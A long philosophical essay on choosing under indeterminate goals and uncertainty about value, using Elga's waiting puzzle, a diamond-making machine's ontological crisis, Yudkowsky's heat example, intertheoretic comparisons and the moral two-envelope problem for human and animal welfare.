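The philosopher Adam Elga found a difficulty with the scoreboard. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 unit, to wait five minutes before choosing. Waiting seems clearly better, since Alpha gets the money and loses no options. But he knows that he will then choose at random, with an even chance of investing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56 if he is Omega, and 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94 if he isn't.

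| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse now | +10 | −90 |
| Wait, then choose at random | +56 | −94 |
| Wait, then invest | +101 | −99 |
| Wait, then refuse | +11 | −89 |

Waiting and then choosing at random is not the best option on either sharpening, so the rules forbid Alpha to wait. Yet whichever choice he makes now, he would have been one unit better off making it later.

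Williams has two main replies. In the first, each sharpening comes with a complete plan for every decision Alpha might face, and an act is permissible if it belongs to a plan not yet ruled out. The best plan on either sharpening begins with waiting, so Alpha should wait. He doesn't have to write out a whole plan, and he never forms a belief about whether he is Omega. The scoreboard is only a record that keeps his acts consistent. The drawback is that Alpha can no longer justify waiting in the usual way, by his present beliefs and desires, because he now gives an even chance to his later choosing badly.

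In the second reply, which Williams calls mind-making, Alpha assumes that he will act rationally in five minutes. On the sharpening where he is Omega, investing will be rational, so he is certain that he will invest, and waiting is worth 101. On the other, he is certain that he will refuse, and waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now best on both sharpenings. When Alpha invests, he also forms the belief that he is Omega, although he has no grounds for choosing it over its opposite. Until then, his credence that he will invest is 1 on one sharpening and 0 on the other, even though he knows that the chance is 50 percent. Williams finds this reply attractive but does not want his whole account to depend on it.

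### Why the rules exclude compromise

Neither reply makes tossing a coin permissible. If the broker pays Alpha the same bonus to let a fair coin decide, the toss is worth 56 or −94, and no later choice of Alpha's could change those values. He may wait and choose at random, but he may not toss a coin that gives the same chances of the same outcomes. Williams accepts this result. He points out that if Alpha invests by his own choice, he will turn down a later refund, but a coin toss rules out neither sharpening, so if Alpha invests because of a coin, he might still take the refund and lose money.

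The rules exclude other compromises too. Williams imagines a patient on the borderline between life and death. A doctor can provide an expensive and excellent treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. If the doctor didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment could be a sensible hedge, because it might help and would waste little. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the rules forbid the cheap treatment, because it isn't best on any sharpening. Giving the expensive treatment is best on every sharpening where the patient is alive, and giving none is best on the rest.

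For the diamond machine, suppose that a further process, E, makes 8 units of carbon-12 diamond and 8 of carbon-14 diamond:

| | Only carbon-12 counts | All carbon counts | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Process B | 4 | 18 | 11 |
| Process E | 8 | 16 | 12 |

A machine with a credence of one half in each reading would run process E. Under Caprice it may run A or B, but not E.

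Hedging protects an agent against a possibility that may turn out to be true. If no fact settles whether carbon-14 counts, neither reading will turn out to be correct, so the machine no longer has that reason to choose E. It might still reasonably choose E because it wants to do fairly well on both readings, though Williams's rules give that aim no weight.

The rules also exclude more or less compromise depending on which sharpenings are admissible. If one way of making the goal precise counted each carbon-14 atom as half a carbon atom, process E would score 12 on it, more than A or B, and Caprice would permit E. Williams thinks it would be ad hoc to add such intermediate sharpenings automatically. That is plausible for survival, since it is hard to see what would make Alpha half identical to Omega. But intermediate values occur naturally when the indeterminacy concerns an exchange rate.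 In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams applies his account to a person deciding whether to give a box of goods to an arts charity or a homeless charity, when the correct weight for the arts could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and there is no fact about where in that range it falls. An option that does fairly well on both values may be best on one of the weights in between, and Caprice would then permit it.

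### More permissive and more cautious rules

The philosopher Seamus Bradley states a more permissive rule, which forbids an act only if some available alternative is determinately better. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) discusses the corresponding rule, called maximality, for agents with a set of probabilities.

Maximality and Caprice permit the same acts when there are only two, but they can differ when there are three. Process A beats E on one reading and process B beats it on the other, but neither beats it on both, so maximality permits E. It also permits Alpha to toss the coin, or to wait in Elga's case. Maximality therefore suits people who think compromise is reasonable better than Caprice does, but it offers less guidance, since it often permits more acts and never fewer. When applied to one choice at a time, it also permits the refund that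 leaves Alpha worse off.

A more cautious agent could choose the act whose worst result is least bad. The diamond machine would then run process A, which never scores below 10. Alpha would refuse to invest, however rich Omega might become, because his worst result would be −100 if he invested and −90 if he refused. Unlike Caprice and maximality, this rule compares numbers from different sharpenings, so those numbers must be on a common scale.

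An agent could also use a decision theory to decide which decision theory to use. Pettigrew argues that a theory cannot be correct if, by its own standard, the agent should not use it, and he finds that nearly all the theories he considers for agents with imprecise credences fail this test. *Choosing How to Choose* (2025) reaches the milder conclusion that popular rules of this kind never straightforwardly undermine themselves. But these rules often forbid an agent to adopt a strategy of randomizing among the acts they permit, and often require the agent to choose as an expected-utility maximizer would. Both works concern sets of credences. If the result carries over to sets of utility functions, it is more of a problem for Randomize than for Caprice, since an agent can satisfy Caprice by picking one sharpening and keeping to it.

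### A borderline promise

In *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017), Williams compares mind-making with two other approaches. He imagines a voter who may have promised at a party to vote for Mary and has since learned that her rival Fred has much better policies. The voter remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous and the voter was drunk enough to make it a borderline case of promising.

One approach treats the voter's doubt as ordinary uncertainty about whether there was a promise. Williams points out that this doubt could be factual or normative, and that the difference may affect the choice. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if it has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and it is a borderline case. An alternative act has an expected value of 0.8. If the doubt is factual and the agent's credence is one half, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent should choose the alternative.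 But Williams believes that agents should disregard normative doubts when deciding what to do. If the doubt is normative, then, the outcome counts as 1 or as 0, and the agent cannot know whether to choose it. He leans towards calling such doubts factual, but says he knows of no compelling argument either way.

A second approach changes the theory of truth. Williams illustrates it with a bower bird that values blue objects and has to choose between making one clearly blue object and two borderline ones. If its goal is to maximize the number of objects that it is *true* to call blue, what it should do depends on the theory of truth. On theories that make borderline statements neither true nor false, the two borderline objects add nothing, so the bird should make the clearly blue one. The bird should make the borderline objects on theories that make borderline statements both true and false,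 because they count as two, and also if truth comes in degrees and it is true to degree 0.6 that each is blue, because they count as 1.2.

The designers of the diamond machine could write its goal in the same way. If it is neither true nor false that carbon-14 counts as carbon, the machine should run process A. If it is both true and false, the machine should run B. If it is true to degree 0.6, the three processes score 10, 12.4 and 12.8, and the machine should run E, the compromise. Williams considers the theory with degrees the most promising of the three. But the machine would need to know the degree to use this theory, and it can't work that out from the fact that its designers didn't mention neutrons.

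Under mind-making, an act is permissible unless it is determinately impermissible, so the voter may vote for either candidate. Anyone who criticized a vote for Fred as a broken promise would be assuming that there was a promise, and that assumption is no better grounded than the voter's own decision.

This standard seems too lenient in another of Williams's examples. Someone has promised to bring the bower bird something blue, and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Bringing the fork is not determinately wrong, so the standard permits it, although the spoon is obviously the better choice. Williams replies that a good agent will choose the spoon because bringing it is the only reliable way to keep the promise. The reply is sensible, but it means permissibility alone doesn't tell an agent what to do.

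### Asking the programmers

The article on ontology identification that describes the diamond machine recommends that the machine ask its programmers what to pursue if several things in its new world model match its goal, especially if the matches call for different strategies. The machine should not optimize a probabilistic mixture of the matches, as if it were unsure which was the true one. In the example above, optimizing such a mixture leads to process E, which is not the best process on either reading.

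If the goal was indeterminate, the programmers' answer would be a new decision, not evidence of what the goal meant all along, and the machine needs a reason to wait for it. Suppose the machine thinks they are equally likely to choose either reading, and it will run A if they choose carbon-12 and B if they choose all carbon. If only carbon-12 counts, asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, less than the 10 from running A at once. If all carbon counts, asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14, less than the 18 from running B at once. Asking is not the best option on either reading, so Caprice forbids it, for the same reason that it forbids Alpha to toss a coin.

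The designers can avoid this by making the programmers' answer part of the goal, so that carbon-14 counts if and only if the programmers would say it does. The machine is then uncertain about what the programmers would say, which is a question of fact. With equal credences, asking first has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14, compared with 10 for A, 11 for B and 12 for E, so a machine that maximizes expected utility will ask.

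But the machine also has to recognize its programmers. The article warns that a goal might describe them in the old ontology's terms, for example as made of carbon atoms. A machine whose new physics contains only quantum fields might then find nobody who fits the description. It would have to reinterpret "programmer" before it could ask its programmers about "carbon".

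## The case that it is uncertainty about what to value

When programmers decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, they are deciding what their machine should value, and they could not settle the question with more measurements. On the view that ontological uncertainty is normative, anyone who translates a goal into a new ontology has to make this kind of judgement.

The argument starts from the gap de Blanc described between the old utility function and the states of the new ontology. Many functions match the old one wherever it applied but assign different values to the new states. Two people could agree on all the physics, and on everything their goal used to imply, and still prefer different functions, so their disagreement would be about what is worth having. Giving every new state a value of zero doesn't avoid this judgement, because that also means choosing one of these functions.

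Someone can accept the externalist's answer, that the goal was about heat all along and that heat has turned out to be motion, and still ask whether motion is worth wanting.

### "There's really no such thing as heat"

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function* applies this argument to heat. He imagines that people value warmth for its own sake. They want the outside world to be warm, just as they want their friends to be happy and not merely seem happy. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some people are horrified and conclude that heat doesn't really exist, and that fast-moving particles have been fooling their nerves.

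Yudkowsky separates two claims that this reaction conflates. The first is that the universe contains no heat over and above the motion of particles, which anyone who accepts the physics will accept. The second, which no experiment supports, is that only such extra heat could be valuable, so people should feel nothing about a universe without it. A person who says "there is no such thing as heat" and stops caring about warmth has therefore made a decision about value, although it may feel like accepting a discovery.

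He explains that it feels that way because people's emotions attach automatically to the picture of the world they are born with, in which warmth is a simple quality of things. Picturing tiny balls moving, however fast, produces no warm feeling. He regards this as a fact about human imagination, not as evidence that the motion is worthless. He suggests that people make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine vibrating particles.

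His alternative to despair is to "rescue" the utility function. The name is modelled on "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new theory must still reproduce the old observations. For example, a Sun-centred astronomy has to explain why the Sun appears to rise. By default, if X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X. For the agent that values heat, this presumably sets c, the value of a unit of motion-heat in units of fluid-heat, to 1.

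Yudkowsky presents the rule as a recommendation about what to value, not as a fact about heat. His main reason is that nobody had good grounds to expect the lowest level of physics to match how people picture the world, so a person who valued only what is basic in physics would almost certainly end up valuing nothing.

### What coherence leaves open

Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of agent. A confused agent has feelings about warmth that it can't reconcile with its physics, and wants to resolve the conflict. An indifferent agent has erased those feelings and does not want them back. A third agent values heat, understood as motion, the way people valued warmth before they had a theory of it. The indifferent agent and the third are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other.

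He therefore concedes that a desire for coherence does not determine which of them the confused agent should become. He appeals instead to the intuitions that a confused person still has, particularly that it isn't very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. This would not persuade an agent that is already indifferent, just as an argument for valuing paperclips would not persuade most people. But he points out that the indifferent agent's lack of interest gives the confused one no reason to become indifferent too.

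The concession supports the claim that neither logic nor physics settles the matter. It gives less support to the claim that the agent is uncertain about an answer rather than lacking one. If two consistent outcomes remain and only the agent's leanings favour either, the goal may be indeterminate. Yudkowsky would reply that a person can ask what they would want if they knew all the facts and had thought for longer, which would turn part of the question into a factual one. People also treat some arguments about value as better than others, and someone who has adopted indifference as an ideal can be talked out of it. People behave this way when they think there is something to get right, though they might be mistaken.

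The default rule leaves further judgements to make. Suppose people had always valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, and then learned that the two are physically quite different. They could go on valuing both as two kinds of warmth, or the discovery might change how they feel about chili. As with carbon-14, they could know all the chemistry and still have to choose between these responses.

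A person may also have had a theory about why warmth is good. Yudkowsky considers someone who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made heat valuable. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, this person could give up on warmth, or look for whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky recommends going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and attaching them to motion, which is what heat turned out to be. He gives the same advice to someone who defined goodness as whatever God wants and then concluded that there is no God.

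It is not always clear how far back to go. Yudkowsky gives the example of Alice, who believes in private property and is disturbed to realize that property consists of atoms, some of which her body constantly exchanges with the atmosphere. She can reasonably keep her theory and apply it to atoms, because she didn't reach it through a factual mistake. But some moral beliefs that people rightly treasure did depend on such mistakes. Many opponents of slavery, he notes, drew on the belief that God had created all human souls equal. A rule of discarding every conclusion that depended on a false belief would discard their opposition to slavery too.

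The heat agent faces the same choice. If it rescues its theory, it wants a fluid and c is 0. If it rescues the feeling behind the theory, c is 1.

### A crisis that people have not resolved

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) is less confident that a rescue will succeed. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its goal refers to everyday objects with shapes and colours. When a prankster replaces its world model with modern particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function can't take particles as input.

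Dai thinks human values have a similar structure. People's everyday models treat the self, other people and inert matter as basic kinds of thing. Pain appears in these models as a sort of label on a person, but physics contains no such labels. A human can be selfish just by treating the object marked "self" differently from the rest. To be selfish, an agent that modelled the world as particles would first need a detailed description of which particles it consisted of.

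People avoid the robot's fate by keeping the old model, along with the values that depend on it, and using physics only for particular predictions. Dai calls this rather clever, since it spares them from deciding exactly which patterns of particles amount to pain. He doubts it would still work if people could run huge numbers of copies of themselves or merge into group minds. Someone who wanted to count everyone's interests equally would then have to decide whether a thousand copies of one person count as a thousand people.

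He also suggests that human values may have no acceptable translation into physics. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so a translation would have to be principled. But evolution assembled human world models piecemeal, and perhaps no principled translation of them exists. A commenter on the post objected that the problem seems to have too many solutions, not too few. Both could be right, because a person who insists on a principled reason for choosing among translations that fit equally well may end up accepting none.

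Dai does not count losing faith in God as a serious ontological crisis. He says an ontology without gods is just the old one with the number of gods set to zero. This is plausible for believers who cared about God's wishes alongside many other things, but less so for the believer in Yudkowsky's example, who had nothing else to ground goodness in.

### Averaging over accounts of value

An agent that is uncertain about value still has to act. MacAskill and colleagues describe Alice (no relation to the property owner), who has £20. She could spend it on a pleasant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Their default advice is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons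 for choosing it:

expected choiceworthiness of an act = the sum, over every theory T, of (credence in T) × (choiceworthiness of the act on T)

This is the expected utility formula with moral theories in place of states of the world. For the heat agent, the theories could be that heat is worth the same whatever it consists of, and that heat has value only if it is a fluid.

Like any weighted average of utilities, this one needs a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues call that condition unit-comparability, and they use other methods where it fails. Carr (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, explains why it can fail. If only happiness has value on one theory and only virtue has value on another, neither theory contains an exchange rate between the two, because each assigns no value to one of them. Their numbers therefore have no common unit, and averaging them would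 be like averaging inches with degrees Celsius.

An agent can then turn to normalization. Lockhart's rule and the variance rule that MacAskill and colleagues prefer are two options. Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli and Christian Tarsney propose setting the unit by something the theories agree on. This looks promising for the heat agent, since both of its accounts assign value to fluid-heat.

But two theories can agree about several sets of cases that imply different units for comparing them. Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* shows this with two theories of population ethics, one that values total happiness and one that values average happiness. Both imply that raising a lone person's happiness from 4 to 10 is three times as good as raising it from 2 to 4, so one could use the same numbers for both theories in one-person worlds. They also agree about that ratio in worlds with two equally happy people,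 but there the totals are 4, 8 and 20, while the averages are still 2, 4 and 10. Matching the theories in two-person worlds therefore requires halving the total theory's numbers, which undoes the match in one-person worlds, and neither theory gives a reason to prefer one match to the other.

### Value under a description

Jennifer Rose Carr, the philosopher who compared inches with degrees, has also proposed a way to avoid comparing theories. The agent considers the true choiceworthiness of each option under that description, as "the genuine degree of moral choiceworthiness", whatever it may be. It then assigns credences to hypotheses about how large that quantity is. Carr gives the formula

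E(a) = the sum, over every possible degree λ, of (credence that a's genuine choiceworthiness is λ) × λ

where the agent defines the possible degrees for its options relative to each other. All the hypotheses concern a single quantity, just as all of Bostrom's machine's hypotheses concern the contents of one envelope. The agent never has to ask how a unit on one theory converts into a unit on another, because no theories enter the calculation.

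Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, objects that comparisons of value need justification even when no theories are being compared. For example, suppose the heat agent gives equal credence to the hypothesis that both kinds of heat are genuinely worth 1 a unit and the hypothesis that only fluid-heat is worth anything. It should burn the wood if fluid-heat is also worth 1 a unit on the second hypothesis, but run the friction machine if fluid-heat is worth only 0.5, and it still needs a reason to choose one number over the other. Aboodi nevertheless argues that an agent can put Carr's method into practice.

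A theory may also contain too little information to average. Carr considers theories that only rank options, and doubts that many of them are credible. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but could not imply that the last step down is much larger than the first. She suggests representing incomplete theories with a range of values instead of a single number. The range is the accurate answer, just as the latitude of Chile is 17 to 56 degrees south, and doesn't express uncertainty about a hidden value. An agent can therefore be uncertain between several accounts of value, some of which are themselves indeterminate.

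### Whether one should hedge at all

Hedden rejects the search for a common unit on more basic grounds. He distinguishes three senses of "ought". What someone objectively ought to do depends on how things are, while what they subjectively ought to do also depends on their uncertainty about descriptive facts, such as whether a pill is a painkiller or rat poison. A "super-subjective" ought would depend on their moral uncertainty as well. Hedden tentatively concludes that we don't need this third sense. On his view, what a person ought to do depends on which fundamental moral theory is true, not on their credences in such theories.

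Hedden argues that the usual reasons for taking ignorance into account don't apply to moral ignorance. People often have no access to the relevant facts, but if fundamental moral truths are a priori, anyone could in principle work them out. It is also doubtful that moral ignorance excuses people the way factual ignorance usually does. Hedden cites Elizabeth Harman's example of protesters who yell at women outside abortion clinics. Harman argues that if abortion is permissible, the protesters are to blame for the distress they cause, even if they formed their beliefs responsibly. Hedden also follows Michael Smith in thinking that good people care about their friends, fairness and honesty, and not about rightness as such. On this view, someone who hedges between moral theories to minimize expected wrongness seems to care about the wrong thing.

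If Hedden is right, the heat agent doesn't need credences about c. It should use its credences about physics together with the correct value of c, running the friction machine if c is above about 0.62 and burning the wood if c is below that. This advice requires no normalization, but an agent that doesn't know c can't follow it.

His case also seems weaker for ontological crises than for other moral doubts. If Yudkowsky is right that indifference to heat and love of motion are both coherent, it is hard to see how a priori reasoning could show that one of them is mistaken. Smith's advice to care about particular things does not help much either. A person who has always cared about other people, and now wonders whether collections of particles can matter in that way, is unsure about the very things Smith would have them care about.

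### Physics and value at once

The heat agent is uncertain about both physics and value, so expected value can mean more than one thing. *Decision under normative uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) distinguishes an ex-ante version, an ex-post version and several hybrids by how much of the uncertainty is included in what each account of value evaluates. In the ex-ante version, each account evaluates the whole gamble, and the agent averages the results. In the ex-post version, each account evaluates only the final outcomes, and the agent averages over both accounts and outcomes.

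Suppose the heat agent is sure that c is 1 but unsure how cautious it should be. It gives a credence of one half to the view that a gamble is worth its average yield, and one half to the cautious view that a gamble is worth only its lowest possible yield. Burning the wood is certain to yield 10 units, so it is worth 10 on both views. The friction machine may yield 2 units or 40.

| | Average-yield account | Cautious account | Equal-weight average |
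|---|---|---|---|
| Wood, either version | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine, ex ante | 13.4 | 2 | 7.7 |
| Machine, ex post | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

The agent should burn the wood under the ex-ante version but run the machine under the ex-post version. The two accounts assign the same value to every final outcome and differ only about risk, so the ex-post version leaves out their only difference. The two versions would give the same recommendation if every account valued a gamble at the average of its outcomes. The accounts already share a unit, so the disagreement doesn't come from the choice of unit, and normalization wouldn't remove it.

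This makes the ex-ante version look better, because it takes each account's treatment of risk seriously. But the agent may also have its own attitude to the risk of acting on the wrong account. In an earlier working paper, Dietrich and Jabarian treat attitudes to normative risk and to empirical risk as separate features on which the versions differ.

### When the two uncertainties depend on each other

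The calculations so far treat the agent's credences about physics and about value as independent. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, describes what can go wrong when they are not. On her birthday, Heloise receives a present from an angel, who knows what is good and is honest. The angel tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She shakes the box and hears a squeal that only two creatures make, the azzip and the buzzip. Heloise is an ethics professor who gives a credence of one half to each of two theories:

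| | Box releases an azzip | Box releases a buzzip |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | +1 | −2 |
| Theory B | −2 | +1 |

She should obviously open the box. If theory A is true, the angel has brought an azzip, and if theory B is true, a buzzip, so opening it is worth 1 either way. But her credence that the box holds an azzip is one half. If she uses that credence under each theory, the expected value of opening the box is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. Leaving it shut is worth 0, so by the standard formula she should not open it.

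In a second case, an honest devil brings the present and promises something very bad. Heloise has the same credences about the creature and about the theories, but opening the box is now worth −2 whichever theory is true. Any rule based only on those separate credences must treat the two presents alike.

Podgorski's repair is to evaluate the act on each theory using the credences Heloise would have if she supposed that theory to be true. Opening the box then scores 1 for the angel's present and −2 for the devil's. Someone like Hedden can't use this repair, because he holds that credences in moral theories play no role in what one ought to do. One possible defence is that a fully rational Heloise would already know which theory is true, and so which creature is in the box. Podgorski finds this hard to believe, since ethics is difficult and Heloise's only failing is that she isn't certain.

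Another defence is to use only the agent's credences conditional on the true moral theory. Podgorski answers with a story about Huck, who is wrongly confident that property rights are inviolable, and Tom, who cares only about pleasure and suffering and is, by stipulation, right to do so. Tom proposes stealing a book that contains the moral truth. He will be pleased if it supports his view and will go on a rampage if it doesn't. If Tom's theory is true, the book will almost certainly please him, so under this rule Huck should steal it. Yet Huck believes the theft would be wrong and would also cause a good deal of misery.

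The same kind of dependence can arise without angels. Podgorski imagines a wise friend, Ulrikke, who spends her Saturdays on whatever cause is worthiest. Someone who becomes convinced that relieving poverty matters most should expect to find her at the homeless shelter on a Saturday. Beliefs about what the universe contains can also depend on beliefs about value. Someone who believes that a perfectly good creator made the best possible world, and then decides that worlds with many intelligent species are better, should become more confident that there is life on other planets.

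Different things being valuable in different ontologies is not enough to cause the problem. The heat agent's equal-value and fluid-only accounts both specify in advance what heat is worth if it is a fluid and if it is motion. The agent can give each account a credence of one half regardless of what it believes about physics, and the standard formula then works.

It does arise if the agent's confidence in an account changes with the ontology. Yudkowsky's argument against a utility function that is zero everywhere could have this effect. The fluid-only account produces such a function only if heat is motion, so an agent that finds this result hard to believe may trust the account less on the supposition that heat is motion. Someone who thinks fundamental truths about value are the same in every possible world may reply that physics can't be evidence about them. But Podgorski points out that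 people's judgements about moral theories plausibly depend on many empirical facts, including facts about human intuitions, and an agent that can't work out the truth about value by reasoning alone has to use whatever evidence it has.

Suppose the agent's joint credences are as follows:

| | Heat is a fluid | Heat is motion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-value account | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Fluid-only account | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
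| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

Burning the wood is worth 10 unless heat is motion and only a fluid counts, so its expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The friction machine's expected value is 0.7 × 2 + 0.25 × 40 = 11.4, so the agent should run the machine. If the agent instead multiplied its total credences together, it would give a credence of 0.15, not 0.25, to the possibility that heat is motion and motion counts. Burning the wood would then be worth 8.5 and running the machine 7.4, so the agent would burn the wood.

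## Whether rival theories share a unit of value, tested on human and animal welfare

The heat agent's last calculation assumed that a unit of fluid-heat is worth the same on both accounts of value. Without a shared unit like this, the agent could not average the two accounts. The most detailed work on whether rival accounts share a unit comes from people who want to compare human suffering with that of other animals. They have money to divide between species and don't know how much each species matters.

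### Two elephants and a human

The essayist Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, imagines that one human and two elephants are about to suffer temporary pain. One button spares the human, another spares both elephants, and you can press only one. You give a credence of one half to the view that every individual counts equally, and one half to the view that individuals count in proportion to the number of neurons in their brains. Tomasik assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. (He admits that this figure is outdated. A better estimate gives elephants about three times as many as humans, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum.)

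In this case, whichever option you use as the unit of value looks worse than the other. If sparing the human is worth 1, sparing the elephants is worth 2 on the view that everyone counts equally and 1/2 on the view that value depends on neuron count. The average is 1.25, which favors sparing the elephants. If sparing the elephants is worth 1 instead, sparing the human is worth 1/2 on the first view and 2 on the second. The average is again 1.25, which now favors sparing the human.

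The puzzle resembles an older one about two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. You pick one at random and may swap it for the other. The other envelope is equally likely to contain half or twice as much as yours, so it seems to be worth 1.25 times as much on average, and you seem to have a reason to swap before looking inside.

*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller, 2024) explains the mistake with envelopes that contain $10 and $20. Swapping loses $10 if you hold the $20 and gains $10 if you hold the $10, so the expected gain is zero. The 1.25 comes from using "the amount in my envelope" as a unit, even though that amount is $20 in one case and $10 in the other.

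Averages of ratios can mislead by much more than this. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a 2024 forum post on comparing charities, describes two programmes, A and B. Each is equally likely to produce 1 or 1,000 units of value per dollar, independently of the other. The average difference in value per dollar is zero, yet the average ratio of B's value to A's is 250.5, which on its own would seem to favour B overwhelmingly. The average ratio of A's value to B's is also 250.5.

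### Facts about elephants and views about elephants

Tomasik argues that the elephant puzzle has a solution if the doubt is factual but not if it is moral. In the factual version, you want to maximize happiness, defined as the number of neurons firing per second in precisely specified parts of the brain. You can create either one happy human or two happy elephants, who would exist for a minute. Scientists have measured human brains and found 1 unit of happiness. They have studied elephants less, and think two elephants are equally likely to have 1/2 a unit or 2 units.

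The elephants' expected happiness is 1.25 units, so you should create the elephants. The human is still equally likely to be half or twice as happy as the elephants. But if the human is happier, choosing the elephants loses only half a unit, and if the elephants are happier, choosing them gains one unit. Had the scientists measured elephants and been unsure about humans, you should have created the human, which is not a paradox because the evidence would have been different.

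In the moral version, you know everything about both brains and are unsure which of two utility functions to adopt. One, f₁, counts neurons, and the other, f₂, counts individuals. Both can assign 1 to the human, and the elephants then have the higher average. But Tomasik points out that multiplying f₁ by 1,000 reverses the result:

| | Neurons count (f₁) | Individuals count (f₂) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
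| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two elephants | 1/2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Human, with f₁ multiplied by 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 500.5 |
| Two elephants, with f₁ multiplied by 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 251 |

As before, the multiplication doesn't change what f₁ itself recommends. In the factual case, nobody could multiply the elephants' happiness by 1,000 in only one column, because the same unit of neural firing applies in both columns.

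Tomasik adds that his argument doesn't depend on whether objective moral truths exist. Your credences could be about which view is correct, or about which view you would adopt if you learned more and thought longer. In either case, you would need a shared unit of value to weigh the views against each other.

As in Hedden's example from population ethics, matching two theories at one point can conflict with matching them at another. Tomasik describes Jim, who has a happy childhood, develops cancer at 23 and dies after several months of suffering. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim's life contained ten times more happiness than suffering, and a negative utilitarian, who gives suffering extra weight, thinks the reverse. If both theories give Jim's happiness the same score, the first could score his happiness and suffering at +10 and −1, and the second at +10 and −100. The average of the two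 theories' totals is then −40.5. If they give his suffering the same score instead, the second theory's scores become +0.1 and −1, and the average is +4.05. Jim's life is bad on the first calculation and good on the second, although each theory's ratio of happiness to suffering is the same in both.

Tomasik considers a rule like Lockhart's, which assigns one value to every theory's best possible outcome and another to every theory's worst. Under this rule, both buttons in the elephant case score 1/2. But he doubts the rule in general, because it would probably favour selfishness. If you are unsure whether only your own welfare matters or that of every animal on Earth, you can probably bring yourself much closer to your best possible life than you can bring the world's animals to theirs. He prefers to imagine a parliament in which factions representing each moral view bargain over how to use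 his resources.

Another objection to normalization, from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, is that several methods that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalization, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

### Counting branches

The same reversal can happen when an agent adopts a new ontology. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe repeatedly splits into branches. Each branch has a "measure", a physical quantity that corresponds to the probability of finding oneself in it. Each split divides the existing measure among the new branches, so the total stays the same.

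Tomasik supposes that today's universe will have split into 1,000 branches of equal measure by tomorrow. You can produce 2 units of value today or 1 unit in each branch tomorrow. If value depends on measure, each branch counts for a thousandth as much as today's universe, so tomorrow's payoffs total 1 unit and acting today is better. If each branch counts as much as the universe it came from, tomorrow's payoffs total 1,000 units and waiting is better.

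Suppose you give each view a credence of one half. If you fix the value of today's universe at 1, waiting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500.5, compared with 2 for acting today. If you fix the value of a branch at 1, today's universe is worth either 1 or 1,000, so acting today is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,001, compared with 1,000 for waiting.

The choice of unit also changes how confident you must be in equal counting before you should wait. You need a credence of slightly over 0.1% if the unit is today's universe, and slightly over 50% if it is a branch.

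Two physicists could agree about every branch and its measure and still disagree about how to count them, so more physics would not settle the question. One reason to use today's universe as the unit is that you valued it before you had heard of branches. But with that unit, an agent with only a slight credence in equal counting would have to care about little besides what matters under equal counting. The philosopher David Wallace puts the rate of branching at trillions of times a second or more, and Tomasik notes that if each split increased the importance of the universe, nearly all its value would lie in its last few seconds.

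### Chickens and grants

In a January 2018 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky described how the weight given to chickens' interests affects where money should go. The organisation estimated that campaigns directed at companies could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. Such campaigns look extraordinarily good on an "animal-inclusive" view, which counts a chicken's interests at least 1% as much as a human's, whereas a "human-centric" view gives chickens' interests no weight and favours spending the money on people.

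Karnofsky compares two ways of combining these views. Method A uses an improved human life as the unit. An improved chicken life is then worth at least 0.01 on the animal-inclusive view and 0 on the human-centric view, so a 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view makes it worth at least 0.001 on average. This would probably be enough to direct a great deal of money to helping chickens. Method B uses an improved chicken life as the unit. An improved human life is then worth at most 100 on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view. Even a 10% credence in the human-centric view makes the average astronomical, so nearly all the money should go to helping humans.

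In one of Karnofsky's hypothetical examples, a dollar can improve either 1,000 years of chicken life or 1/500 of a year of human life. If the two views are equally likely, and the first values a chicken-year at 1% of a human-year while the second values it at zero, its expected value is 0.005 human-years. The dollar then does 2,500 times more good if spent on chickens. Switching from method A to method B would reverse that.

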